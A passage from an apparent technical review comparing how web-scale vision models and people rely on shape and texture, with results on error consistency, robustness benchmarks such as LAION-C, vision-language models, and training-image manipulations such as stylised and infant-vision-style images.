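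It is also unclear how much of the 87% shape bias comes from scale. Djolonga and colleagues report no benchmark results for smaller models trained on the same images. SWAG, the network that Huber and colleagues compared with children, learned from 3.6 billion images, nearly as many as ViT-22B, but had a shape bias of 45% at most. The number of training images alone therefore can't explain ViT-22B's score. SWAG is a much smaller, convolutional network, and the differences in size, architecture and labels could all matter.

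ViT-22B and ViT-e allow a better comparison of accuracy because they learned from the same images. Djolonga and colleagues froze the parameters of both models and fitted a new output layer to each. On ImageNet, ViT-22B scored 89.5% and ViT-e 89.3%. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places, ViT-22B scored 74.3% and ViT-e 71.5%. A larger model can handle unfamiliar photographs better even without more data and with almost no improvement on ordinary ones. These results don't show whether its remaining errors are more human-like.

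### How the readout changes the scores

Resolution is one of several choices that change a model's score after its main training has finished. For shape bias, the clearest example is fine-tuning. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on the cue-conflict images with and without fine-tuning. CLIP had a shape bias of 59.8% when prompted with the class names, while a version that other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 32.1%.

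This drop reflects a change in the cues the model uses. Gavrikov and colleagues also report cue accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies by either shape or texture. It was about 83% for both versions of CLIP, so the share of all images classified by shape fell from 50% to 27%. The fine-tuned version had also been trained on CLIP's 400 million images, but comparatively brief training on ImageNet removed much of its shape bias.

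ViT-22B was also fine-tuned on ImageNet and still had a shape bias of 87%. Its shape bias may have been higher before fine-tuning, or fine-tuning may have changed the model less.

The effect of prompts is less certain. Jaini and colleagues reported that CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one prompt and 57% with 80 prompts. Gavrikov and colleagues did not find such a large difference. They compared a set of 80 prompts with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and with the class name alone. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the shape bias was between 60% and 61% each time. The two studies' results are fairly close for 80 prompts but differ by about 20 points for one prompt.

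The prompt's wording may explain the disagreement, since Jaini and colleagues used a single prompt that described a "bad photo" of each class. They may also have tested a different CLIP model, because they name ViT-L/14, the largest version, in their text but ViT-B, a smaller one, in their tables. Until someone tests both prompts on the same model, the 80% looks more like the result of an unusual prompt than a typical score for CLIP.

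Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, a model trained to write captions for nine billion images. They used one prompt because using CLIP's 80 prompts lowered CapPa's accuracy on ImageNet. CapPa's shape bias was higher than that of most ordinary classifiers but lower than that of the image generators they tested.

The readout also affects robustness. Djolonga and colleagues trained a text encoder to match the outputs of the frozen ViT-22B, so that the model could classify images from text prompts, as CLIP does. With this readout, it scored 85.9% on ImageNet and 87.6% on ObjectNet. With the new output layer, the same frozen model scored higher on ImageNet (89.5%) but much lower on ObjectNet (74.3%). Some of the difference may come from the number of classes available to each readout.

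Larger models do not reliably have a higher shape bias when the readout stays the same. With 80 prompts, a five-billion-parameter version of EVA-CLIP, an open family of models similar to CLIP, scored 65.6%, while an eight-billion-parameter version scored 58.3%. The larger version matched one of the two cues slightly more often, so discarded answers do not explain its lower score. It classified 54% of all images by shape, compared with 60% for the smaller one. The larger version also took larger images, so model size may not be the cause.

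### Vision-language models

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and gives text answers to questions about images. The encoder, often CLIP's, converts the image into a series of numbers, which the language model processes along with the question. An entire language model serves as the readout, and it could in principle change which cue decides the answer.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested this on the cue-conflict images. They asked each model "Which option best describes the image?" and gave it a lettered list of the 16 categories. In a second test, they asked for a short description and used a separate text model to find the closest category. Nineteen models gave usable answers to the multiple-choice question, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision.

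Shape bias averaged 61.6% for the multiple-choice question and 63.9% for the descriptions. The multiple-choice scores ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. All were well above the 22% of a ResNet-50 and well below the 96% of people. The model with the highest shape bias was not the one that named the shape most often:

| Model | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Images classified by shape |
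|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 53% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 53% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 73.8% | 41% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 33% |

People named the shape on 78% of the images. GPT-4V's figure is low partly because it refused to answer on about 10% of them.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that vision-language models rely more on shape than purely visual models do. This is true when the models are compared with networks trained on ImageNet, but much less clear when they are compared with their own encoders. For eleven models, the team also tested the encoder alone by prompting it with the class names. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost exactly zero, and only four were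 statistically significant. Most of the preference for shape therefore seems to come from the encoder.

The errors also come largely from the encoder. When every answer other than the shape counts as an error, the error consistency between a model and its encoder was between 0.51 and 0.79, compared with 0.331 between two people on these images. At 0.79, the model and its encoder disagree about whether to name the shape on about one image in nine, and at 0.51 on about one in four. The language model changes a minority of the decisions, sometimes toward the shape and sometimes away from it.

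The encoder passes on information about both shape and texture, but the language model's answer tends to reflect only one of them. In three models that exposed answer probabilities, nearly all the probability went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture options were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the images. Shape bias did not increase with the size of the language model. In LLaVA-NeXT, it was 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0% with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

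Users can shift the balance between shape and texture by rewording the question. The team asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture", then had another language model search for more effective instructions. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best instructions brought shape bias down to 49% or up to 72%, with little change in cue accuracy. The search used the test images, so the instructions may work less well on other images.

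People respond to instructions in a similar way. In the original 2018 experiments, telling people to ignore the shape and name the texture lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%. The human score that models are compared with therefore also depends on the instructions given. But even people told to ignore the shape had about the same shape bias as InternVL-Chat had when its instructions favoured shape.

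Gavrikov and colleagues also compared the models' errors with those of the ten people who had classified the cue-conflict images. The vision-language models agreed with people more than networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet did. This comparison covers only one of the 17 sets, and on that set agreement tends to rise as models name the shape more often.

### The newest models tested

The vision-language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *More Accurate, Less Human*, from August 2026, covers 45 models, both newer and older, including 23 closed commercial ones. The most recent model with its own published result is Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark tables from Jaini and colleagues end in 2023, so they do not include DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, widely used image encoders that Meta and Google released in 2025.

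In one test, *More Accurate, Less Human* compares the errors of 45 models with those of ten people on silhouettes. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than people. Four of those 34 also matched the error consistency between people, which averages a kappa of 0.489 on this test. The other 30 had a median kappa of about 0.38, or 78% of the human level.

These four models show that a model can be more accurate than people and still tend to misclassify the same images they do. Results from Noisy Student and the 224-pixel version of ViT-22B had suggested that these two properties conflict. However, the test of the four models used silhouettes, one of the five image types on which error consistency already rose with accuracy in the 2021 survey. It included none of the 12 types on which error consistency did not rise with accuracy.

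Even on silhouettes, higher accuracy did not generally bring more human-like errors. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of error consistency. Both models learn by matching images with text, so this training does not guarantee human-like errors. Among vision-language models with public parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP's encoder, had the highest error consistency but never reached human accuracy, and every model that was more accurate than people had lower error consistency.

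The results for closed models show little about the effect of training data. Their developers generally do not publish how many images they used, and the models also differ in size, training methods and how much they reason before answering. Any of these factors may explain the scores of the four that matched people.

### Judgements of image similarity

Shape bias and error consistency both concern how models and people name objects. Researchers have also compared models with people on a simpler visual judgement, how similar two images look. Larger and more accurate models often match human judgements of similarity less closely.

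Djolonga and colleagues tested ViT-22B on a collection of such judgements called BAPPS. People saw a small piece of an image and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. The model's choice is the copy that produces internal responses closer to the original's. Its score is the average percentage of people who made the same choice, so random guessing would give 50.

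The images in BAPPS are small, so the team first adapted ViT-22B to ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It classified 84.2% of them correctly, about 16 points more than the best models trained directly on images of that size. But its similarity score was only 64.9, far below the scores of those models. An untrained ViT-22B, with random parameters, scored 62.3, so training on four billion images had added less than three points. A different way of comparing the internal responses raised the score to 66.2.

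ViT-e has less than a fifth of ViT-22B's parameters and was trained on the same images, yet it scored slightly lower still. The increase in size therefore did not cause ViT-22B's low score. The models with better scores differ in many ways, including architecture and training data, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) separated some of these influences using a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers with systematically varied model size, training data and training settings. The test images came from TID2013, which contains 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, and human ratings of the resulting quality. For each pair of original and distorted images, the researchers measured how much the model's two outputs differed, then checked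 whether the pairs with the largest differences were also those that people had rated as most degraded.

Larger models matched the human ratings less well. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images shown, including repeats, stayed the same. Showing each image more often lowered the match, most of all in the largest models. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and other methods for helping models generalise also lowered it. Overall, models that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the human ratings less well.

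These results may partly follow from what a classifier learns to do. A good classifier gives the same answer for a clean photograph of a dog and a noisy one, so its output should depend little on the noise. People who rate image quality must instead notice the noise. A person can recognise the dog and also see that the picture is noisy, but the test uses only the final output of the model's encoder. Earlier layers might match people's ratings better. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models recognise objects in a less human-like way, though it does count against the broader idea that models become more human-like in every respect as they grow.

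### Controlled scaling series

Separating the effects of model size and data requires many training runs that change one factor at a time. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) ran more than 600. They trained standard networks of several designs and sizes on ImageNet or on EcoSet, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. To vary the amount of data, they used either the full dataset or between 1 and 300 images per category.

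They compared each model with primate behaviour and with the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. They tested how well each model's internal responses predicted recordings from four of these areas. For behaviour, they fitted the same kind of simple classifier to every model using 2,160 labelled images, then tested it on 240 others. The behavioural score measures how closely the model's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. Using the same kind of classifier for every model avoids much of the difficulty in comparing ViT-22B with CLIP.

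The behavioural match kept improving as models used more computation in training, while the match with the brain levelled off. Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the two trends with these curves, where S is the score, 1 is a perfect match and C is the number of training operations divided by 10^13:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

brain: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

The first curve slowly approaches a perfect match, a score of 1. Ten times as much computation removes only about 13% of the remaining distance, and halving that distance takes roughly 100,000 times as much. On this curve, a score of 0.5 requires about 3 × 10^20 operations and a score of 0.75 about 3 × 10^25. These figures are rough because they are very sensitive to the exponent. The second curve can never exceed 0.48, however large the model.

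Adding data improved the match with the brain more than adding parameters did. The estimated limit of this match was 0.44 when the models were enlarged using all the available images, compared with 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet when the training set was enlarged. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate from a joint fit of both factors that a tenfold increase in computation should go toward about five times as many training images and twice as many parameters.

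Gokce and Schrimpf's runs do not fully separate the effect of more distinct images from that of more training. Most of the models went through their training set 100 times, whatever its size, so a larger set also meant more training steps. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues kept the total number of images shown constant and found that ten times as many distinct images made little difference. They used another measure of human-likeness, so the two results do not conflict, but some of the apparent effect of data in Gokce and Schrimpf's runs may come from longer training.

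The kind of image also mattered. The researchers trained a small ResNet on several other datasets. General pictures of objects from a larger version of ImageNet led to about the same scores as the curves predicted. Photographs of places led to lower scores, and 1.2 million images of handwritten digits led to almost no improvement over an untrained network.

Architecture mattered most when there was little data. Convolutional networks matched the brain recordings fairly well even before training, while vision transformers needed many more images to catch up. CORnet-S, the network with feedback connections, also had an early advantage that faded as the training set grew. With enough data, all the architectures reached similar scores.

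The steady improvement in behaviour does not necessarily contradict the small gains in error consistency in the 2021 survey, because the two measures differ. Gokce and Schrimpf found that their behavioural score closely followed a model's accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas error consistency corrects for accuracy. Their results therefore support the claim that more data makes a model's confusions more human-like on average, but they do not show that models and people increasingly fail on the same images.

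The series also ends far below web scale. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own models on at most 13.5 million images, about 300 times fewer than ViT-22B was trained on. They also tested 94 ready-made models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Those with extensive training matched behaviour better, but their match with the brain still levelled off. The ready-made models differ from one another in the same uncontrolled ways as those in earlier surveys. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

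## Tests with images that web-scale models are less likely to have seen

A model may do well on altered images because it generalises as people do, or because it trained on similar ones. A network trained on ImageNet has seen few sketches, so it must apply what it learned from photographs to a new style to recognise one. But the web contains many sketches, greyscale photographs and blurry snapshots. When a web-scale model closes the robustness gap on such images, this may be because its training data covers more kinds of image.

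OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers mostly study this question with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and with versions of CLIP trained on it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that renditions (sketches, paintings, graphics and other pictures with flat or simplified textures) make up 14% of a 200-million-image LAION set and about 1% of ImageNet.

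People have seen many drawings too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who learn from a lifetime of varied experience rather than a fixed training set. A model that has trained on drawings may therefore be a fairer match for a person than one that has not. But its score on drawings cannot show that it would recognise objects in a style new to it.

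### Removing drawings from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP depends on web images that closely resemble the test images. They combined 200 million LAION images with ImageNet and used an existing CLIP model to measure the similarity between images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet image and removed every web image that resembled the test image more closely than that ImageNet image did. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white drawings, this removed 8.3 million images.

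They then trained a CLIP model from scratch. It recognised 44.8% of the sketches, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on the full set. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. Removing the closest matches reduced CLIP's advantage over such a network by only about 15%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

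Close matches to the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's robustness. But the training set still contained many other drawings, as the team acknowledged. For example, if a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could remain.

The 2024 experiment removed renditions of every kind. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They kept only the images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained both. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

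| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. The number of images, the architecture and the training objective stayed the same, so the difference must come from the content of the training set.

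Training on more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were consistently about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random LAION images. The largest web-scale models have trained on dozens of times more images, and the ratio could change at that scale, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that it would.

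The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. When the team applied the new classifiers to the earlier training set, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, about 11 million, were still renditions. CLIP doesn't need close matches to the test drawings in its training data, but it does need drawings of some kind to reach its usual accuracy.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much training on some visual styles helps CLIP models recognize another. They trained the models on captioned ImageNet photographs mixed with pictures in other styles. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, and 30.1% when the training set also contained clip art, infographics, paintings and simple doodles, but no sketches. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so the other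 styles provided a little over two fifths of the total gain.

Adding sketches of only some of the classes that the model had to choose from slightly lowered its accuracy on the remaining classes, to 28.1%, compared with training on no sketches. Adding sketches of classes that were not among the choices raised it to 36.9%. The model had probably learned a shortcut. For example, if it has seen sketches of dogs but none of cats, it can learn that a sketched animal is a dog. The models failed to generalise to doodles even when their other training images were varied.

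After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP does worse on datasets that differ strongly from ImageNet, according to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025).

### Whether drawings explain human-like errors

These experiments measured accuracy, not shape bias or agreement with human errors. It is therefore only an inference that web drawings could explain the human-like scores of web-scale models on sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes.

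There are good reasons to suspect this. All three kinds of image would count as renditions, and they are among the five sets on which error consistency rose with accuracy in the 2021 survey, perhaps because models have to use outlines there, as people do. Learning to match drawings with captions would give a model practice at using outlines. A model trained without drawings would probably recognise far fewer sketches, and its low accuracy would limit how high its error consistency could be.

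Lonnqvist and colleagues tested models on outlines broken into dots and short lines. Such images are presumably rare on the web, yet models trained on about five billion images approached human accuracy on them. Familiarity with this exact kind of picture is therefore unlikely to explain their accuracy, though ordinary drawings could still have helped by teaching the models to use contours.

A direct test would run the model-vs-human images through CLIP models trained with and without renditions. The cue-conflict images would be especially informative because they contain natural textures, so they look less like ordinary drawings. If shape bias were much lower in the model trained only on photographs, drawings in the training data would explain much of the difference between CLIP and ImageNet-trained networks.

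### New distortions in LAION-C

Researchers can also test web-scale models on invented distortions that the web probably lacks. The LAION-C benchmark has six such distortions, each at five strengths. The strongest levels are so hard that either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. The test contains more than 130,000 images in 16 categories, so guessing is right about 6% of the time.

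The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. EVA-02-L is a vision transformer and one of the two best models tested.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of similar colour replace each tile | 51% | 58% | 28% | 54% |
| Vertical Lines: short coloured lines replace the picture | 44% | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Glitched: parts of the picture and its colours shift sideways | 71% | 79% | 21% | 78% |
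| Luminance Checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 53% | 63% | 23% | 94% |
| Geometric Shapes: overlapping shapes cover the picture | 34% | 40% | 21% | 76% |
| Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the picture | 29% | 36% | 7% | 41% |

The human scores come from 19 students, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so the "best person" differs from row to row. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the model-vs-human experiment, so short viewing time can't explain the models' lead. After each image, the students had two seconds to choose a category, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy.

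EVA-02-L beat the average person on all six distortions. It did far better than the best person on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes, and about as well on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. The best person outperformed every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, did much worse than the average person on every distortion.

Among the 58 vision models in the study, training on more images did not always lead to a higher score. One vision transformer trained on 14 million images averaged 47%, while another of similar size, trained on the larger LAION dataset, averaged 36%. The second model cuts images into larger patches, which may partly explain its lower score. The study also tested two general-purpose AI models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54% and 50%, slightly above the average person's 47%.

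*LAION-C* offers three pieces of evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to web-scale models, each from a comparison with ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. The researchers easily found images like those of ImageNet-C in LAION. Models scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, calculated from a CLIP model's internal responses, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

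The low scores are weak evidence because the researchers deliberately chose hard distortions. The difference measure is more direct, but it doesn't rule out similar images on the web. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are established styles.

The team also fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51% to 94%, and from 19% to 90% at the strongest level. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, but the model's earlier training had not taught it to use it.

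High accuracy on LAION-C does not necessarily mean human-like recognition. On average, stickers cover 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. Some models can still name the class, and *LAION-C* suggests that they use the visible background, though it does not test this. It also suggests that training models such as EVA to fill in hidden parts of images made them better at recognizing covered objects.

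The error consistency results are harder to interpret. A caption gives the range of kappa between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Each image has only one human answer, so these values can't be compared with the agreement between two people. The team also appears to have calculated kappa from the answers to weak and strong distortions together, which would raise the values. Klein and colleagues point out that the study reports no confidence intervals. The results fit the team's conclusion that accurate models use different strategies from people, but are not enough to establish it.

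### Objects in unusual poses

Most of the distortions in these benchmarks leave the object in its usual pose. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses background-free images made from 51 three-dimensional computer models, both upright and rotated in various directions. Observers chose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

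Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed by a burst of moving noise. All of them later saw the same images without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
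| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The image-only networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but their accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the objects were rotated. The best of them, SWAG, scored 70.1% on unusual poses despite training on 3.6 billion images.

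The choice of images put networks at a disadvantage, which exaggerates the gap between them and people. The researchers used Noisy Student to select the rotated images, taking 51 that it recognised and 45 that it did not, and also took the wrong names from its guesses. The selection did not create the gap, however, since the five other networks averaged 80% on the 51 images that Noisy Student recognised, while people with no time limit were nearly perfect.

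Gemini was the only model family to match people who had unlimited time. It may be better than the other models at recognising rotated objects, but Ollikka and colleagues note that the three-dimensional models of the objects were available online and that Gemini may have trained on them. Google has published too little about Gemini's training data to determine whether it did.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the extra viewing time may let the brain gather more evidence, and may allow more feedback and eye movement than a brief glimpse does. Eye movements probably don't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because that interval is too short for them.

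People who saw unusual poses for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the image-only networks, so unequal accuracy should have little effect on their error consistency. The networks still agreed significantly more with one another than with people. Selecting half of the difficult images from Noisy Student's failures may have increased this agreement. The networks averaged 80% accuracy on the images that Noisy Student recognised and 54% on the others, while people did about equally well on both.

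Individual errors may show how the networks differ from people. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, possibly because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. Most people misidentified a jellyfish that could be mistaken for a lampshade, but the networks recognised it. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, but a few examples chosen after the test are only weak evidence for this.

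### Where the robustness gap has closed

When people see an image for 200 milliseconds, the best models match or exceed them on most of the model-vs-human images. Strong blur is an exception. Xu and colleagues compared different distortions on a common scale, based on how much each one lowers human accuracy:

difficulty score = (L_distorted − L_normal) / s_normal

Here L is people's average accuracy after a logit transformation, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The divisor s_normal is the standard deviation of their transformed accuracy on normal images, so a score of −3 means transformed accuracy has fallen by three standard deviations. The researchers sorted the distortions into four groups by this score, and in the hardest group people could only guess.

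In the next hardest group, people often outperformed models on low-pass filtered photographs. With high-pass filtering and low contrast, people and models ranked largely as they had on milder versions. Across these three distortions, two people usually agreed more about which images were hard than a person and a model did. Xu and colleagues found that the errors of models trained on both images and text were most consistently the closest to human errors.

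People given 2.5 seconds to look no longer have an advantage over the best models on most LAION-C images. The models are well ahead when shapes cover the object or the lighting varies from square to square, and about level with the best people when the distortion breaks up the whole picture.

With no time limit, people are still far better than image-only networks at recognising objects in unusual poses. The unusual-pose experiment is the only one of these that varied viewing time for the same images. Longer viewing might restore a human lead on some of the model-vs-human distortions, but the 200-millisecond results cannot show whether it would.

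## Experiments that alter the training or test images

Web-scale models differ from ImageNet networks in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what makes a model rely on shape. A cleaner method is to keep the network and the number of training images fixed and change only the images themselves. Several such changes have raised shape bias above 80%, higher than in most web-scale models. Their effect on error consistency has varied much more, and the largest gain on the full benchmark came from an experiment that involved no training.

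### Training on stylised images

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues suspected that training on ImageNet made networks rely on texture, since texture alone is enough to classify its images fairly well. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is redrawn in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Because the style is unrelated to the image's class, texture no longer predicts the label.

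A test with a network limited to 9-by-9-pixel windows confirmed that the method worked. The network had scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but when trained on stylised images, it had the correct class among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of them, compared with 79.0% for a normal ResNet-50. The researchers also used a different style-transfer technique from the one used to make the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the shape bias test just by getting used to one technique's side effects.

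The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. About a million training images are therefore enough for a convolutional network to learn to classify by shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to favour this.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on both kinds of image. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its score on Pascal VOC, a test of finding objects in a scene.

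| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The team named the last network Shape-ResNet and took its scores as a sign that relying on shape improves recognition in general. Later figures from the same group make this doubtful. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues list shape biases of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and three networks trained with stylised images. They do not say which figure belongs to which network, but 21.4% fits the standard network and 81.4% the one trained only on stylised images. That leaves 20.5% and 34.7% for the two networks trained on both stylised and ordinary images. The lower score probably belongs to Shape-ResNet, since its training ended with ordinary photographs.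 If so, the most accurate network had no more shape bias than a standard ResNet-50, and its gains had some other cause.

The network trained only on stylised images did better than the standard one on almost every distortion the team tried, including noise, low contrast and scrambled local structure, although it had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur was the exception because paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, which the network may have learned to use. So a network can have a strong shape bias and still depend on fine detail, perhaps because sharp edges help define a shape.

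### Cropping, colour and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for ordinary causes of texture bias. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn, by training networks to name one or the other in images where the two conflicted. The fairest of these tests used large letters made of many small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

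The texture bias must then come from something in ImageNet training, and one cause was random cropping. Standard training rarely uses a whole photograph. It takes a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When the researchers used crops from the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

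They next altered the appearance of half the training images. Random noise alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%, while rotating the images had no effect. The effects added up when they combined these changes. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training change | Shape bias | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
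|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More of the images altered | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

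This rise came from shape answers replacing texture answers. Discarded answers do not explain it, because the networks in the first and last rows both matched one of the two cues on about 60% of the images. Accuracy on sketches improved mostly with colour distortion and stopped rising after the change in cropping, while shape bias went up by another 13.5 points.

The final network's shape bias of 62% is about the same as CLIP's, although the network learned from 1.3 million photographs and CLIP from 400 million. Developers choose cropping and colour settings separately for each model, and surveys of existing models rarely account for these choices. Some of the shape bias that seems to come from more data may come from these settings instead.

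### Training images modelled on infant vision

Newborns see the world blurred, pale and low in contrast, and their vision takes years to mature. Some psychologists think this poor start is useful because it forces the brain to learn coarse structure before fine detail. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on networks in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images, heavily at first and then less and less. They did not degrade the test images.

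Each training image goes through three steps that depend on the simulated age. The first step blurs the image to match the sharpness of vision at that age. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 0.3 pixels for normal adult vision and about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision. A person with 20/600 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal vision sees from 600 feet.

The second step imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. It splits the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose power is below a threshold:

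threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest component in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the whole image gets through.

The third step mixes the colour image with a greyscale copy, where S is colour sensitivity at that age:

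result = (1 − S) × greyscale image + S × colour image

Lu and colleagues made three versions of this schedule. One pass through the training set represents one month of life in the slowest version, two months in the middle one and four in the fastest, so the network trained on the slowest version spends the most time on degraded images. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks trained on the 1.5 million images of EcoSet.

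| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Full-quality images throughout | 34% | 63% |
| Fastest development | 70% | 65% |
| Middle version | 83% | 59% |
| Slowest development | 90% | – |

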